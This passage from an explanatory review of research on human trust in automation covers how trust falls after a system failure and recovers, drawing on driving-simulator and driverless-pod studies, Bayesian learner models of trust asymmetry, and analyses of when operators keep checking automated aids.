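In two German driving-simulator experiments, the failure was much gentler. Halfway through an automated motorway drive, the car signalled a malfunction, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The driver then drove by hand briefly before the automation took over again. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a short questionnaire after each overtaking manoeuvre.

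In the first experiment, 16 people had the malfunction and 15 did not. Trust in the malfunction group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, or 11 percent, then rose to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. Later in the drive, this group rated the car at 5.99, compared with 5.72 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect of the malfunction was probably a little smaller than 11 percent, because trust also dipped by about 0.1 in the other group at the same point. The questionnaire was longer at that point, which may have made people more critical.

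The second experiment tested the effect of an explanation. Twelve drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and that the car would then stop safely. They also experienced such a stop during practice. When the malfunction came, their trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67. Among 11 drivers who had been told only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, rose to 5.55 at the next rating, and reached 5.96 by the end of the drive.

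The informed drivers had both an explanation and some practice, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. In the first experiment, everyone had been through a mild malfunction during practice without hearing the reason for it, and trust still fell when the next one came. This suggests that the explanation may matter more than the exposure. However, the groups are tiny, and a fall that is significant in 11 people but not in 12 others does not establish a difference between the groups.

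*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which people who knew an automated system's limitations in advance kept most of their trust when it erred. An expected failure gives operators much less new information about the automation than an unexpected one, so a small fall in trust may be the right response.

Trust can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. The first experiment included two planned handovers, in which the car reached the limit of what it could do and asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped slightly at the first handover and recovered. After the second, near the end of the drive, it was still falling at the last rating, whether or not the driver had experienced the malfunction. Only one rating followed the return to automated driving, so the experiment could have missed a slower recovery.

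Trust fell by about 10 percent here and about 30 percent in Ebinger and colleagues' drives, as one would expect from the two failures. The car here announced a problem and stopped safely, while theirs swerved into the next lane and left the driver to notice the danger and deal with it. The timing of the ratings may add to the difference. Ebinger and colleagues asked for ratings 10 seconds after the swerve, whereas the other drivers answered after they had seen the car stop safely and had driven by hand for a while.

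### Does an early failure do more damage than a late one?

Researchers have given opposite answers, and much of the disagreement comes from how they combined the trust ratings. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot whose autonomy became unreliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability affected their trust, as well as how often and when they switched between control modes. In a robot experiment the following year, ratings taken after the run did not show the trust people had lost when reliability dropped early.

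Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments outside driving that disagree on whether early or late failures harm trust more. In one, people filled in a trust questionnaire at the end, and late failures appeared to do more harm. The researchers attributed this to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight. In the other, people reported changes in their trust during the run, and early failures appeared to do more harm when the researchers summed these reports.

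Both results can come from people who react to early and late failures in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust starts at 7, drops by 3 when the automation fails, and regains one point on each good trial until it is back at 7. If the failure comes on the second of ten trials, the ratings are 7, 4, 5, 6, and then 7 for the remaining trials. The final rating is 7 and the ten ratings add up to 64. If the failure comes on the tenth trial, the final rating is 4 and the sum is 67. The late failure looks worse by the final rating because trust has had no time to recover. The early failure looks worse by the sum because the sum includes the low ratings during recovery, which the session ends too soon to record for the late failure.

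Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after the first swerve. They expressed the fall as a percentage of the earlier rating, because trust builds up during a drive and a higher rating can fall further. The average fall was 30.9 percent after the early failure and 34.6 percent after the late one, and the difference was not significant. They had predicted a larger fall after an early failure, reasoning that drivers who know a system better can make more sense of its mistakes.

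Individual drivers differed a great deal, with standard deviations of 27 and 21 percentage points, so the estimate is imprecise. The initial fall could be up to about 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure than after an early one, or up to about 19 points larger. This is evidence against a very large effect of timing, but a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The timing of a failure may matter more for how quickly trust recovers than for how far it falls. Between 2016 and 2018, Jaguar Land Rover Research gave people rides in a small driverless pod that travelled at no more than about 6 miles per hour. Proctor describes one trial in which 25 people took nine trips of about four minutes each and rated their trust after every trip. On the fifth trip, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres away and lost all power. The wall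 was a fabric sheet and the stop was programmed, but the passengers learned this only afterwards. In a second trial, another 25 people had the same near miss on their first trip.

Trust dropped by about the same amount in both trials. People who had already had four good trips recovered immediately, and by the seventh trip they trusted the pod more than they had just before the near miss. People whose first trip went wrong took about seven trips to return to their starting level of trust. Proctor suggests that the earlier good trips gave the first group an idea of what the pod could do, so they could treat the near miss as a momentary glitch.

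After nine pod trips each, eight good and one bad, the two groups reported identical trust. The order of the trips affected trust along the way but seems not to have affected its final level. If that holds more widely, an early failure delays trust without lowering it permanently, at least while people keep using the automation.

These were small pilot trials, and Proctor reports no statistical tests. The two groups took part in separate trials, so they may have differed in other ways. Their baselines also differed, since the late group had to return to the trust it had built over four trips, and the early group to the trust it had before its first ride. Proctor set out to study how the nature of a failure affects trust, but both trials used the same near miss and varied only its timing. His warning that a more severe incident would have a greater effect is reasonable, but these trials didn't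 test it.

Ebinger and colleagues' experiment cannot confirm the difference in recovery, because the late-failure group drove for only about three minutes after the second swerve. The life-support students whose aid failed at the first fault do fit the pattern, since their trust was also slow to recover.

It is also unclear whether recovery depends on how much time passes or on the number of successes. In another of Proctor's trials, people who took eight four-minute trips in the pod reported more trust than people who took four eight-minute trips, although both groups rode for 32 minutes without a failure. If rebuilding trust works like building it, several short uses after a failure would restore trust faster than one long use. But the people who took more trips also had more breaks and answered the questionnaire twice as often, and either difference could have affected the ratings.

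### The studies side by side

The falls in this table are not strictly comparable. Percentage falls on a scale that starts at 1 depend on the scale, and the first rating after a failure came 10 seconds later in one study and five correct diagnoses later in another. How often people gave ratings also limits the precision of the recovery times, so trust that recovered "by the next rating" may have recovered well before then.

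| Study and task | Failure | Fall in trust | Time or successes to recovery | Was recovery complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray, pasteurisation plant | Pump fault lasting one trial | About 3 points out of 10 for the largest fault, more if performance drops (from the equation) | Most of it after one good trial, the rest over several more | Yes, but the equation allows nothing else |
| Manzey and colleagues, life-support aid | Wrong diagnosis at the first fault | Steep, but nobody measured the lowest point | About 20 correct diagnoses, by estimate | Roughly to the starting level, but not to that of students who had seen no failure |
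| Ebinger and colleagues, early failure | Two strong swerves of about 20 seconds | 31 percent after the first | Rising 10 seconds after the second swerve, and over the next two ratings | Yes |
| Ebinger and colleagues, late failure | The same | 35 percent after the first | The drive ended about three minutes after the second swerve | Unclear |
| First pull-over experiment, driving simulator | Car signals a malfunction and stops safely | 11 percent | By the next rating | Yes |
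| Second pull-over experiment, drivers without an explanation | The same | 8 percent | Nearly by the next rating, fully by the one after | Yes |
| Second pull-over experiment, drivers with an explanation | The same | 1 percent, not significant | No clear fall to recover from | Does not apply |
| Proctor, driverless pod, fifth trip | Near miss with an apparent wall | Sharp | One or two trips | Yes, and trust then rose higher |
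| Proctor, driverless pod, first trip | The same | About the same as on the fifth trip | About seven trips | Yes, to the level before the first trip |

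## Why does one failure outweigh many successes?

Researchers call it trust asymmetry when one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it. Much of this asymmetry comes from how informative each outcome is. When a system is usually right, people expect it to succeed, so they learn more from a failure than from another success. An unbiased learner would also react more strongly to the failure, so the asymmetry is a bias only if people react more than that learner would.

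### How large is the asymmetry?

Yang and colleagues measured trust in an aid after every trial, in a task where it failed often enough to compare failures with successes. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, then distracted them for four minutes by having them write about famous people. In each of the 40 trials that followed, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. The aid then recommended one of the two, and participants could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90 percent of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

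| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Where the person was wrong both times, a failure of the aid moved trust 2.6 times as much as a success (4.2 points against 1.6). Where the person was right both times, a failure moved trust 3.1 times as much (3.7 points against 1.2). The other two combinations were too rare to analyse.

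The final outcome also mattered. Among people whose first answer was right and whose aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. Because the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases, Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. But people were probably more willing to switch when they trusted the aid more, and trust that starts higher can fall further, so some of the difference may not be due to the outcome.

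People also judged the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust more when their first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their first answer had been right, though this difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues treat this pattern as another bias, but it may be partly reasonable. Correct advice is more useful to someone whose own answer was wrong, and an error on an easy picture may be stronger evidence of an unreliable aid than an error on a hard one.

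### What would an unbiased learner do?

A learner who wants to know only how often the aid is right, and who assumes that its reliability never changes, needs just two numbers: *a*, the count of successes, and *b*, the count of failures. Both can include imaginary cases that represent the learner's opinion of the aid before using it. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible reliability is. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the learner's estimate of the chance that the aid will be right next time. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey of trust models, describes this approach as basic and widely used.

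Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Suppose the aid fails once and then succeeds *k* times. The estimate is back to its old level when

(a + k) / (a + b + 1 + k) = a / (a + b)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves kb = a, so k = a/b. The learner needs as many new successes as the earlier record had for each failure.

With 19 successes and 1 failure, the estimate is 19/20, or 95 percent. One more failure lowers it to 19/21, or 90.5 percent, and it then takes 19 successes in a row to return it to 95 percent (38/40). A success instead of that failure would have raised the estimate only to 95.2 percent. The failure therefore moves this learner's estimate 19 times as far as a success would, even though the learner has no bias.

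The number of successes needed to make up for one failure depends only on how reliable the learner thought the aid was. How far that estimate falls depends mainly on how much experience it is based on. The three learners in the table all start with an estimate of 95 percent. The fractions in the top row represent a tentative estimate, based on the equivalent of only two cases.

| Successes and failures counted so far | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after it | Successes needed to return |
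|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 95% | 63% | 19 |
| 19 and 1 | 95% | 90.5% | 19 |
| 190 and 10 | 95% | 94.5% | 19 |

Slow recovery is therefore not evidence of bias. An unbiased learner who had thought the aid was right about 95 percent of the time would also need about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, which matches the estimate from the life-support experiment. A drop in trust larger than the person's experience justifies is better evidence of overreaction. For an unbiased learner, one failure lowers the estimate of the aid's reliability by a fraction 1/(a + b + 1), which shrinks with every case.

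The drops in trust that Yang and colleagues measured are about as large as they should be, if their participants started without a firm opinion of the aid. Suppose a learner starts as if they had already seen one success and one failure, then uses an aid that is right 80 percent of the time. Over the trials in Yang and colleagues' analysis, the learner would lower their estimate of the aid's reliability by an average of 4.6 points after each failure and raise it by 1.8 points after each success. The participants' trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a failure and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a success.

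This match depends on the assumed starting point, so it doesn't prove that the participants were unbiased. If they began with an opinion as firm as one based on 20 cases, an unbiased learner's estimate would fall by only about 2 points per failure, and the participants' reactions would be roughly twice as strong as they should have been. Nobody measured how firm their initial opinions were. The match is also incomplete, because the learner's estimate would rise by about 2.2 points per success with the 70 percent aid but only 1.3 with the 90 percent aid, whereas Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes.

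People with very little experience should react strongly to a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people read a short document about a construction robot and then worked with it. Their trust was 76.5 after the robot succeeded and 57.0 after it failed, a fall of about a quarter. If those ratings are percentages, a learner whose earlier experience counted as three cases should lose about that much trust. In another task the robot failed again, and trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1. The learner would have had more experience by then and should have lost only about 13 points. People may have overreacted, or they may have thought that success at the earlier task was weak evidence about this one.

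By the same calculation, the 31 percent fall in the driving study would match a learner with experience worth about two cases. That seems too little experience for drivers who had already completed two drives, but the calculation gives a dangerous swerve the same weight as any other error.

### Do people give failures extra weight?

Extra weight can be written into the same model. Let each success add w_s to *a* and each failure add w_f to *b*. The number of successes needed after one failure becomes

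k = (w_f / w_s) × (a / b)

The a/b part applies to everyone who trusts the system. Only the ratio w_f/w_s measures how much more heavily a person weighs a failure than a success.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted this model to trust ratings from 39 people. Each person steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, helped by a detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted w_s, w_f and the starting values of *a* and *b* separately for each person, using the first ten ratings and then one in every ten.

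On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another existing model. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Guo and Yang lacked data for some of the older models' inputs and removed them. They attribute their model's advantage partly to how its predicted trust stabilizes with experience, so a failure can have a large effect early on but a small one later. They report that w_f was generally larger than w_s but don't give average values.

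*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) gives values for how much successes and failures affected trust among 130 people whose threat detector was right only 62 to 70 percent of the time. On average, a success counted 1.64 toward trust and a failure counted 2.57 against it, so a failure had about 1.6 times the weight of a success. With those weights, someone who believed a system was 95 percent reliable would need about 30 successes to make up for one failure, compared with 19 if both counted equally.

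But the weights behind this average differed greatly between people. Chung and Yang sorted people into three types by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and predictable, gave failures slightly less weight than successes (1.88 against 2.21). The 14 "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and the model fitted them badly. The 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout, gave failures far more weight than successes (6.48 against 0.43). Without the disbelievers, failures would have a lower average weight than successes.

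Even the disbelievers' weights may not describe a strong reaction to failure. In the model, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

where *r* is the system's reliability. With equal weights this is simply *r*. The only way the model can keep trust near 10 percent in a detector that is right two-thirds of the time is to make failures count for far more than successes. These people may just have disliked the detector from the start.

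The formula suggests that the level at which trust settles is a better test for bias than how long trust takes to recover. If people give failures extra weight, their trust will stay below the system's true reliability however long they use it. With Chung and Yang's average weights, trust in a 95 percent reliable system would settle at about 92 percent. An unbiased learner's estimate would also recover slowly after a failure, but it would eventually reach 95 percent.

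*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) removed the arithmetic part of the asymmetry by using an AI that was right exactly half the time. Over 50 trials, 200 people saw the AI's stated confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and then learned whether it was. Li and Steyvers estimated separately how strongly people adjusted after the AI's correct answers and after its errors. When the AI was overconfident, people's general trust moved more after errors, but in another condition it moved more after correct answers. A fixed tendency to weight failures more heavily would not produce this reversal. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn faster from whichever outcome is more informative.

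### When is a deeper fall justified?

The counting learner considers every possible reliability. Operators often have a narrower question, such as whether a system is as good as the manufacturer claims. Suppose a system is either 99 percent or 90 percent reliable. A failure is ten times as likely if it is the 90 percent system (10 percent against 1 percent). A success is only 1.1 times as likely if it is the 99 percent system (99 against 90). To cancel one failure, the successes must multiply up to 10:

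1.1^k = 10, so k = ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24

If an operator is deciding whether a system is 95 or 80 percent reliable, one failure favours 80 percent by a factor of 4 and each success favours 95 percent by a factor of about 1.19, so it takes about 8 successes to offset one failure. This number depends on what level of reliability the operator is trying to rule out.

Operators may also suspect that something has just broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is normally 99 percent reliable, but the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it has developed a lasting fault and is now right only half the time. Before any failure, the operator should expect it to be right about 97 percent of the time. After one failure, the operator should put the chance of a fault at about 72 percent and expect the system to be right only about 63 percent of the time.

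This fall is much deeper than a long record of successes would otherwise allow, but it is also easier to reverse. A broken system would soon fail again, so each success is strong evidence that nothing is broken. Six successes in a row restore the operator's confidence, while a counting learner who started at the same level would need about 28. A sharp fall followed by a quick recovery can therefore be a sensible response to a possible fault. The driverless-pod passengers who had four good trips before their near miss reacted in a similar way.

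People do seem to allow for changes in reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an aid whose reliability usually shifted without warning. After each case, the students estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. Their estimates followed the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent cases had a large effect. The counting learner can't behave this way, because it gives the oldest case as much weight as the latest.

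Strickland and colleagues examined an alternative, the delta rule, in which a person moves the estimate a fixed share of the way towards each new outcome. If that share is a tenth, a failure lowers an estimate of 95 percent to 85.5 percent, and about ten successes restore it. The drop is about twice as large as for the learner with 19 successes and 1 failure, and recovery takes about half as many cases. Such a large drop would be an overreaction if the aid's reliability were fixed, but old cases are less relevant when conditions change.

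### A rating is not a probability

Trust ratings and estimates of reliability can change differently, although most of the comparisons above treat them as the same thing. Strickland and colleagues describe judged reliability as one component of trust, alongside influences such as workload and the risk of the decision. The students in their data gave probabilities, which an experimenter can compare directly with the aid's record.

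A trust rating may also reflect how often the operator expects failures. When the operator's estimate of reliability falls from 95 to 90.5 percent, the expected failure rate nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.5 percent. An operator whose job is to deal with failures could reasonably report a large drop in trust after this small drop in estimated reliability. The rating scale can exaggerate the asymmetry further, because someone who has already given the highest rating can report a loss of trust but not a gain.

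Counting also requires the operator to find out whether the automation was right. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Outside the laboratory, operators often learn the truth only when something goes visibly wrong. They then have clear evidence of the failure but only a vague impression of the successes, many of which they never checked. If they don't count those successes, trust will recover slowly even if they correctly weigh the evidence they have.

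### What might people add to the arithmetic?

The simplest psychological explanation is negativity bias, a general tendency to give bad events more weight than good ones. In the model, this would make w_f larger than w_s in most people and most situations. Guo and Yang's 39 participants generally fit this pattern, but the largest group in Chung and Yang's study doesn't, and neither do Li and Steyvers' results. The falls in the recognition experiment can also be explained without negativity bias. The bias may exist in some people, but the evidence that it is the main cause of trust asymmetry is weak.

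A related idea comes from research on how the public sees technological risks. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which is now known as the asymmetry principle. He had found that bad news about nuclear energy affected people's reported trust much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

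These surveys show that the asymmetry extends well beyond automation, but they don't show that it is irrational. A serious accident reveals more about how a plant is run than a year without one. The effect of news should also depend on what people already believed. A learner who thinks a system is right only 20 percent of the time should react four times as strongly to a success as to a failure. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's reactions depended on both the kind of news and their initial trust, as an unbiased learner's would.

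*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* objects that Slovic did not separate confidence from social trust. Confidence depends on whether performance meets a standard, so a single lapse can damage it, while social trust depends on shared values and is more resilient. Even if this is right, the asymmetry would still apply to automation, because an operator's trust in a diagnostic aid is mostly confidence in its performance.

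Another explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema, and so judge a machine's errors especially harshly. High expectations would slow recovery, because even an unbiased learner who thinks a system is 99 percent reliable needs 99 successes to make up for one failure. But they would not by themselves make trust drop much further after the failure. If this explanation is right, people's original expectation is wrong, but their reaction to the failure may be reasonable.

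The available data don't support the idea that high expectations make people weigh failures more heavily. Chung and Yang measured expectations of near-perfect performance before the task. The disbelievers, whose fitted weights favoured failures most, had the lowest expectations, averaging 1.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.88 for the Bayesian decision makers. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same ordering of expectations among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone.

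However, neither study is a fair test of a first failure after a long run of successes. Participants in both knew the automation was imperfect, and hardly anyone in Chung and Yang's sample expected perfection. The disbelievers had little trust to lose. Testing the explanation properly would require participants with high expectations of a system they have not yet seen fail.

A failure can also show that the operator's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the automation works and when it is likely to err, is wrong. If an operator believes that an aid fails only when a sensor is dirty, and then sees it fail with a clean one, the earlier successes become a weaker guide to what happens next because the operator's trust rested on a mistaken understanding. In the counting model, this is like moving from the middle row of the learner table to the top row, where the opinion counts as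 only two cases and a single failure lowers it to 63 percent. Strickland and colleagues test a model with a similar jump, in which people keep their estimate until they have enough evidence that it is wrong and then change it all at once.

If this explanation is right, an expected or explained failure should damage trust less than a surprising one. This is consistent with the drivers who knew why their car might pull over and lost almost no trust when it did. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot's unexpected behaviour harmed trust less when the robot explained its decisions. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research from 2003 in which feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid relying on it too much or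 abandoning it.

Negativity bias alone would not predict these results, because a failure is still a negative event after it has been explained. An unbiased learner would behave much as these people did. An operator who knows why the aid failed can distrust it in similar cases and keep relying on its record in others, but without that knowledge, the operator has reason to doubt all of its advice.

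## Does checking fade again as trust returns?

Operators check more after a failure, but the evidence is mixed on whether they check less again as their trust returns. In the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, trust recovered while checking stayed high. In the motorway drives of Ebinger and colleagues, monitoring seemed to fall back before trust had finished recovering. In an experiment with an aid that improved over 300 trials, people's accuracy rose with the aid's while their trust in it fell. Such mismatches can be reasonable, because a trust rating doesn't measure how much effort a check takes or how serious an error would be, and both affect whether the check is worthwhile.

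### How long does the extra checking last?

In the life-support experiment, students who experienced an early failure checked more than the others for the whole session, and the gap did not change detectably over two hours. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

However, even students without an early failure opened 92 percent of the necessary gauges, so if the extra checking after an early failure had disappeared completely, the figure would have fallen by only about five points. A partial decline would be hard to detect with 22 students in each group.

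The measure also left out gauges that were useful but not essential. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues tracked a wider set that included them. Students opened fewer gauges from this set over time, but still opened more than 90 percent of the necessary ones. The researchers see this as efficient, because the students had learned which gauges were decisive. But it also means people can check less overall without changing the number reported for the second experiment.

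Bahner and colleagues counted the gauges students opened per minute during quiet periods, a measure with no such ceiling. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked more, and this extra checking did not shrink detectably over the first nine faults of the main session.

The aid then missed the tenth fault. Only 18 percent of these students failed to catch it in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard that failures were possible. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second failed to catch it in time. The second group had caught up after a single missed alarm in the main session, while the first group did no worse than before. These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen people, but they show no sign that the benefit of training wore off during the 100-minute session.

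An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with 24 people, used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. People who had experienced these failures later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The effect on commission errors is much less certain. Manzey and colleagues report an overall error rate of 21 percent, or about 5 people, and those who made the error tended to be the ones who checked least. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had come from the group without failures in training.

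In another experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic fault-repair system. For some the system was fully reliable, for others it misdiagnosed faults, and for the rest it failed to detect them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that made both kinds of error. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during this session, but the kind of failure people had experienced in training still affected their errors. People who had trained with undetected faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

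This fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that practice with missed alarms did not improve the checking of diagnoses. People seem to remember which part of the system failed and keep trusting the rest. The loss of the trust differences is less informative, because everyone saw the same failures during the test and unbiased learners' opinions would also have converged. The result does not show that a week without using the system would have had the same effect.

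### Why behaviour can lag behind trust

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, summarise a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which people tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to work by hand when they did not. They seldom mixed the two within a trial. Their choice also depended on what they had been doing before and on a personal preference for one or the other.

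Gao and Lee built these tendencies into a mathematical model. The operator holds a belief about how capable the automation is, and trust follows that belief with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s B(n) + ε

T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the belief, ε is a random fluctuation, and s sets how quickly trust responds. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5, a value that had fitted earlier data from a similar task. At this value, trust closes half the gap between itself and the belief at each step. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about their own manual control. The operator switches between automatic and manual control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold.

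Because of the threshold, whether an operator uses the automation at a given level of trust depends on what they were doing before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-confidence is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.2. An operator using the automation will continue until trust falls below 0.4. After switching to manual control, the same operator will not return to the automation until trust rises above 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, the operator could be doing either, and trust can recover from 0.4 to 0.8 without any visible change in behaviour.

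The size of the change in behaviour also depends on where trust starts. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the chance of using automatic control was about 61 percent when trust equalled self-confidence, which reflects a slight bias towards automation. When trust fell to 0.3 below self-confidence, the chance dropped to about 25 percent. The same 0.3 fall in trust, from 0.8 to 0.5 above self-confidence, lowered the chance only from about 99 to 95 percent. An operator with little confidence in manual control may therefore lose a good deal of trust in the automation and still use it.

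Not using the automation can also cut off the evidence that would restore trust. Operators can judge some automation without relying on it. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch a radar's performance even when they do not accept its information. But a person can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. An operator who stops using this second kind of automation after a failure cannot see that it has recovered. In the model, the operator's belief then drifts slowly back towards their initial opinion. With the setting that fitted the data slightly better than the alternatives, the belief closes 2 percent of the remaining gap at each step, so closing half the gap takes about 34 steps.

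Gao and Lee simulated faults in both kinds of automation. The simulated operators behaved alike until the automation recovered. After that, those who could see its performance were more likely to return to it, and the others were more likely to keep working by hand. Gao and Lee suggest this difference could explain some conflicting results. In Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation experiment, trust did not recover fully when the pump became more reliable, whereas people in other studies went back to automation without delay.

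The support for this explanation comes from simulation rather than from observing people. Gao and Lee did compare their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice plant, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how much these operators used automatic control. But the researchers had chosen some of the model's settings to fit those data. Every trial also began in automatic control, so all the operators saw how the automation was performing before they could switch it off. The data therefore could not test what happens when an operator can't see the automation's performance.

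### Learned carelessness

An operator who keeps using automation without checking it may miss its failures, just as one who stops using it misses its successes. Manzey and colleagues describe how skipping checks could become a loop. Good advice raises trust, and higher trust leads the operator to put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows from a skipped check, the operator becomes more likely to skip the next one. They compare this to "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, moving the operator toward less trust and more checking.

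When automation is reliable, skipping a check rarely has bad consequences. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who skips 20 checks in a row has a 36 percent chance of encountering no errors. The chance is 82 percent if the aid is right 99 percent of the time and 98 percent if it is right 99.9 percent of the time. An operator who skips checks also won't notice errors that have no visible consequences, so the operator's experience can be even more reassuring than these figures suggest.

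The life-support data only partly support the loop. Students who had seen no failure came to trust the aid more, but they did not open detectably fewer of the necessary gauges. Two hours may have been too short for carelessness to develop, or it may have developed in a way that did not show in their clicks. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed had kept up the routine of checking but paid less attention to it. If so, checking can get worse without any change in the log.

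### When is a check still worth making?

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the loss from accepting an error. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that the automation is wrong this time. If a check always reveals an error, it pays while

p × L > c

Now suppose the operator starts with no opinion and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. In the counting model from the previous section, this is the same as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After one real failure and *n* real successes, the estimate is

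p = 2 / (3 + n)

Checking therefore stops being worthwhile when *n* reaches 2L/c − 3. The table compares this with L/c − 2, the point at which checking would stop being worthwhile if there had been no failure.

| Loss, as a multiple of the cost of a check | Successes until checking stops paying, with no failure | Successes until checking stops paying, after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17 |
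| 20 | 18 | 37 |
| 100 | 98 | 197 |

One failure roughly doubles the number of successes for which checking remains worthwhile. Yet this operator's estimate of the automation's reliability falls from 50 percent to 33 percent after the failure and returns to 50 percent after a single success. A trust rating that followed this estimate would recover too, but the operator would have good reason to keep checking for another 16 successes at the lowest stakes in the table and another 196 at the highest.

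With lower stakes, it can be reasonable to stop checking before trust has recovered. The learner in the previous section had 19 successes and 1 failure, which gave an estimated 5 percent chance of an error. After another failure, the estimate took 19 successes to return to that level. If an error costs 25 times as much as a check, checking was already worthwhile before the new failure and stays worthwhile for 29 successes after it, 10 more than the estimate needs to recover. If an error costs only 15 times as much, checking was not worthwhile before the new failure. It becomes worthwhile afterwards, but for only 9 successes, and the estimate is still above 5 percent at that point.

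Whether trust recovers before or after checking fades, the operator could therefore be weighing costs sensibly. But if checking was worth the effort before the failure, the operator should still be checking when trust returns to its old level.

These numbers would change if a check caught only half of the errors. The check would be worth half as much, so after one failure it would stop being worthwhile at 7 successes instead of 17, or at 97 instead of 197. The numbers also depend on the operator knowing that each apparent success was real. If errors are invisible without a check, an operator who stops checking learns nothing more, and the estimate doesn't change.

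The calculation also assumes that the automation's reliability never changes. An operator who thinks conditions change may count only recent cases. If the operator counts only the last 50, the estimated chance of an error cannot fall below 1 in 52, however long the run of successes. Checking would then remain worthwhile indefinitely if an error were more than 52 times as bad as having to check.

People may not weigh the downsides in this way. In a similar analysis, Sheridan and Parasuraman used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Gao and Lee, who discuss that analysis, regard such calculations as useful for design but not as a description of how operators decide. Even so, researchers can use the calculation as a standard for judging whether an operator is complacent.

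### Why the studies may disagree

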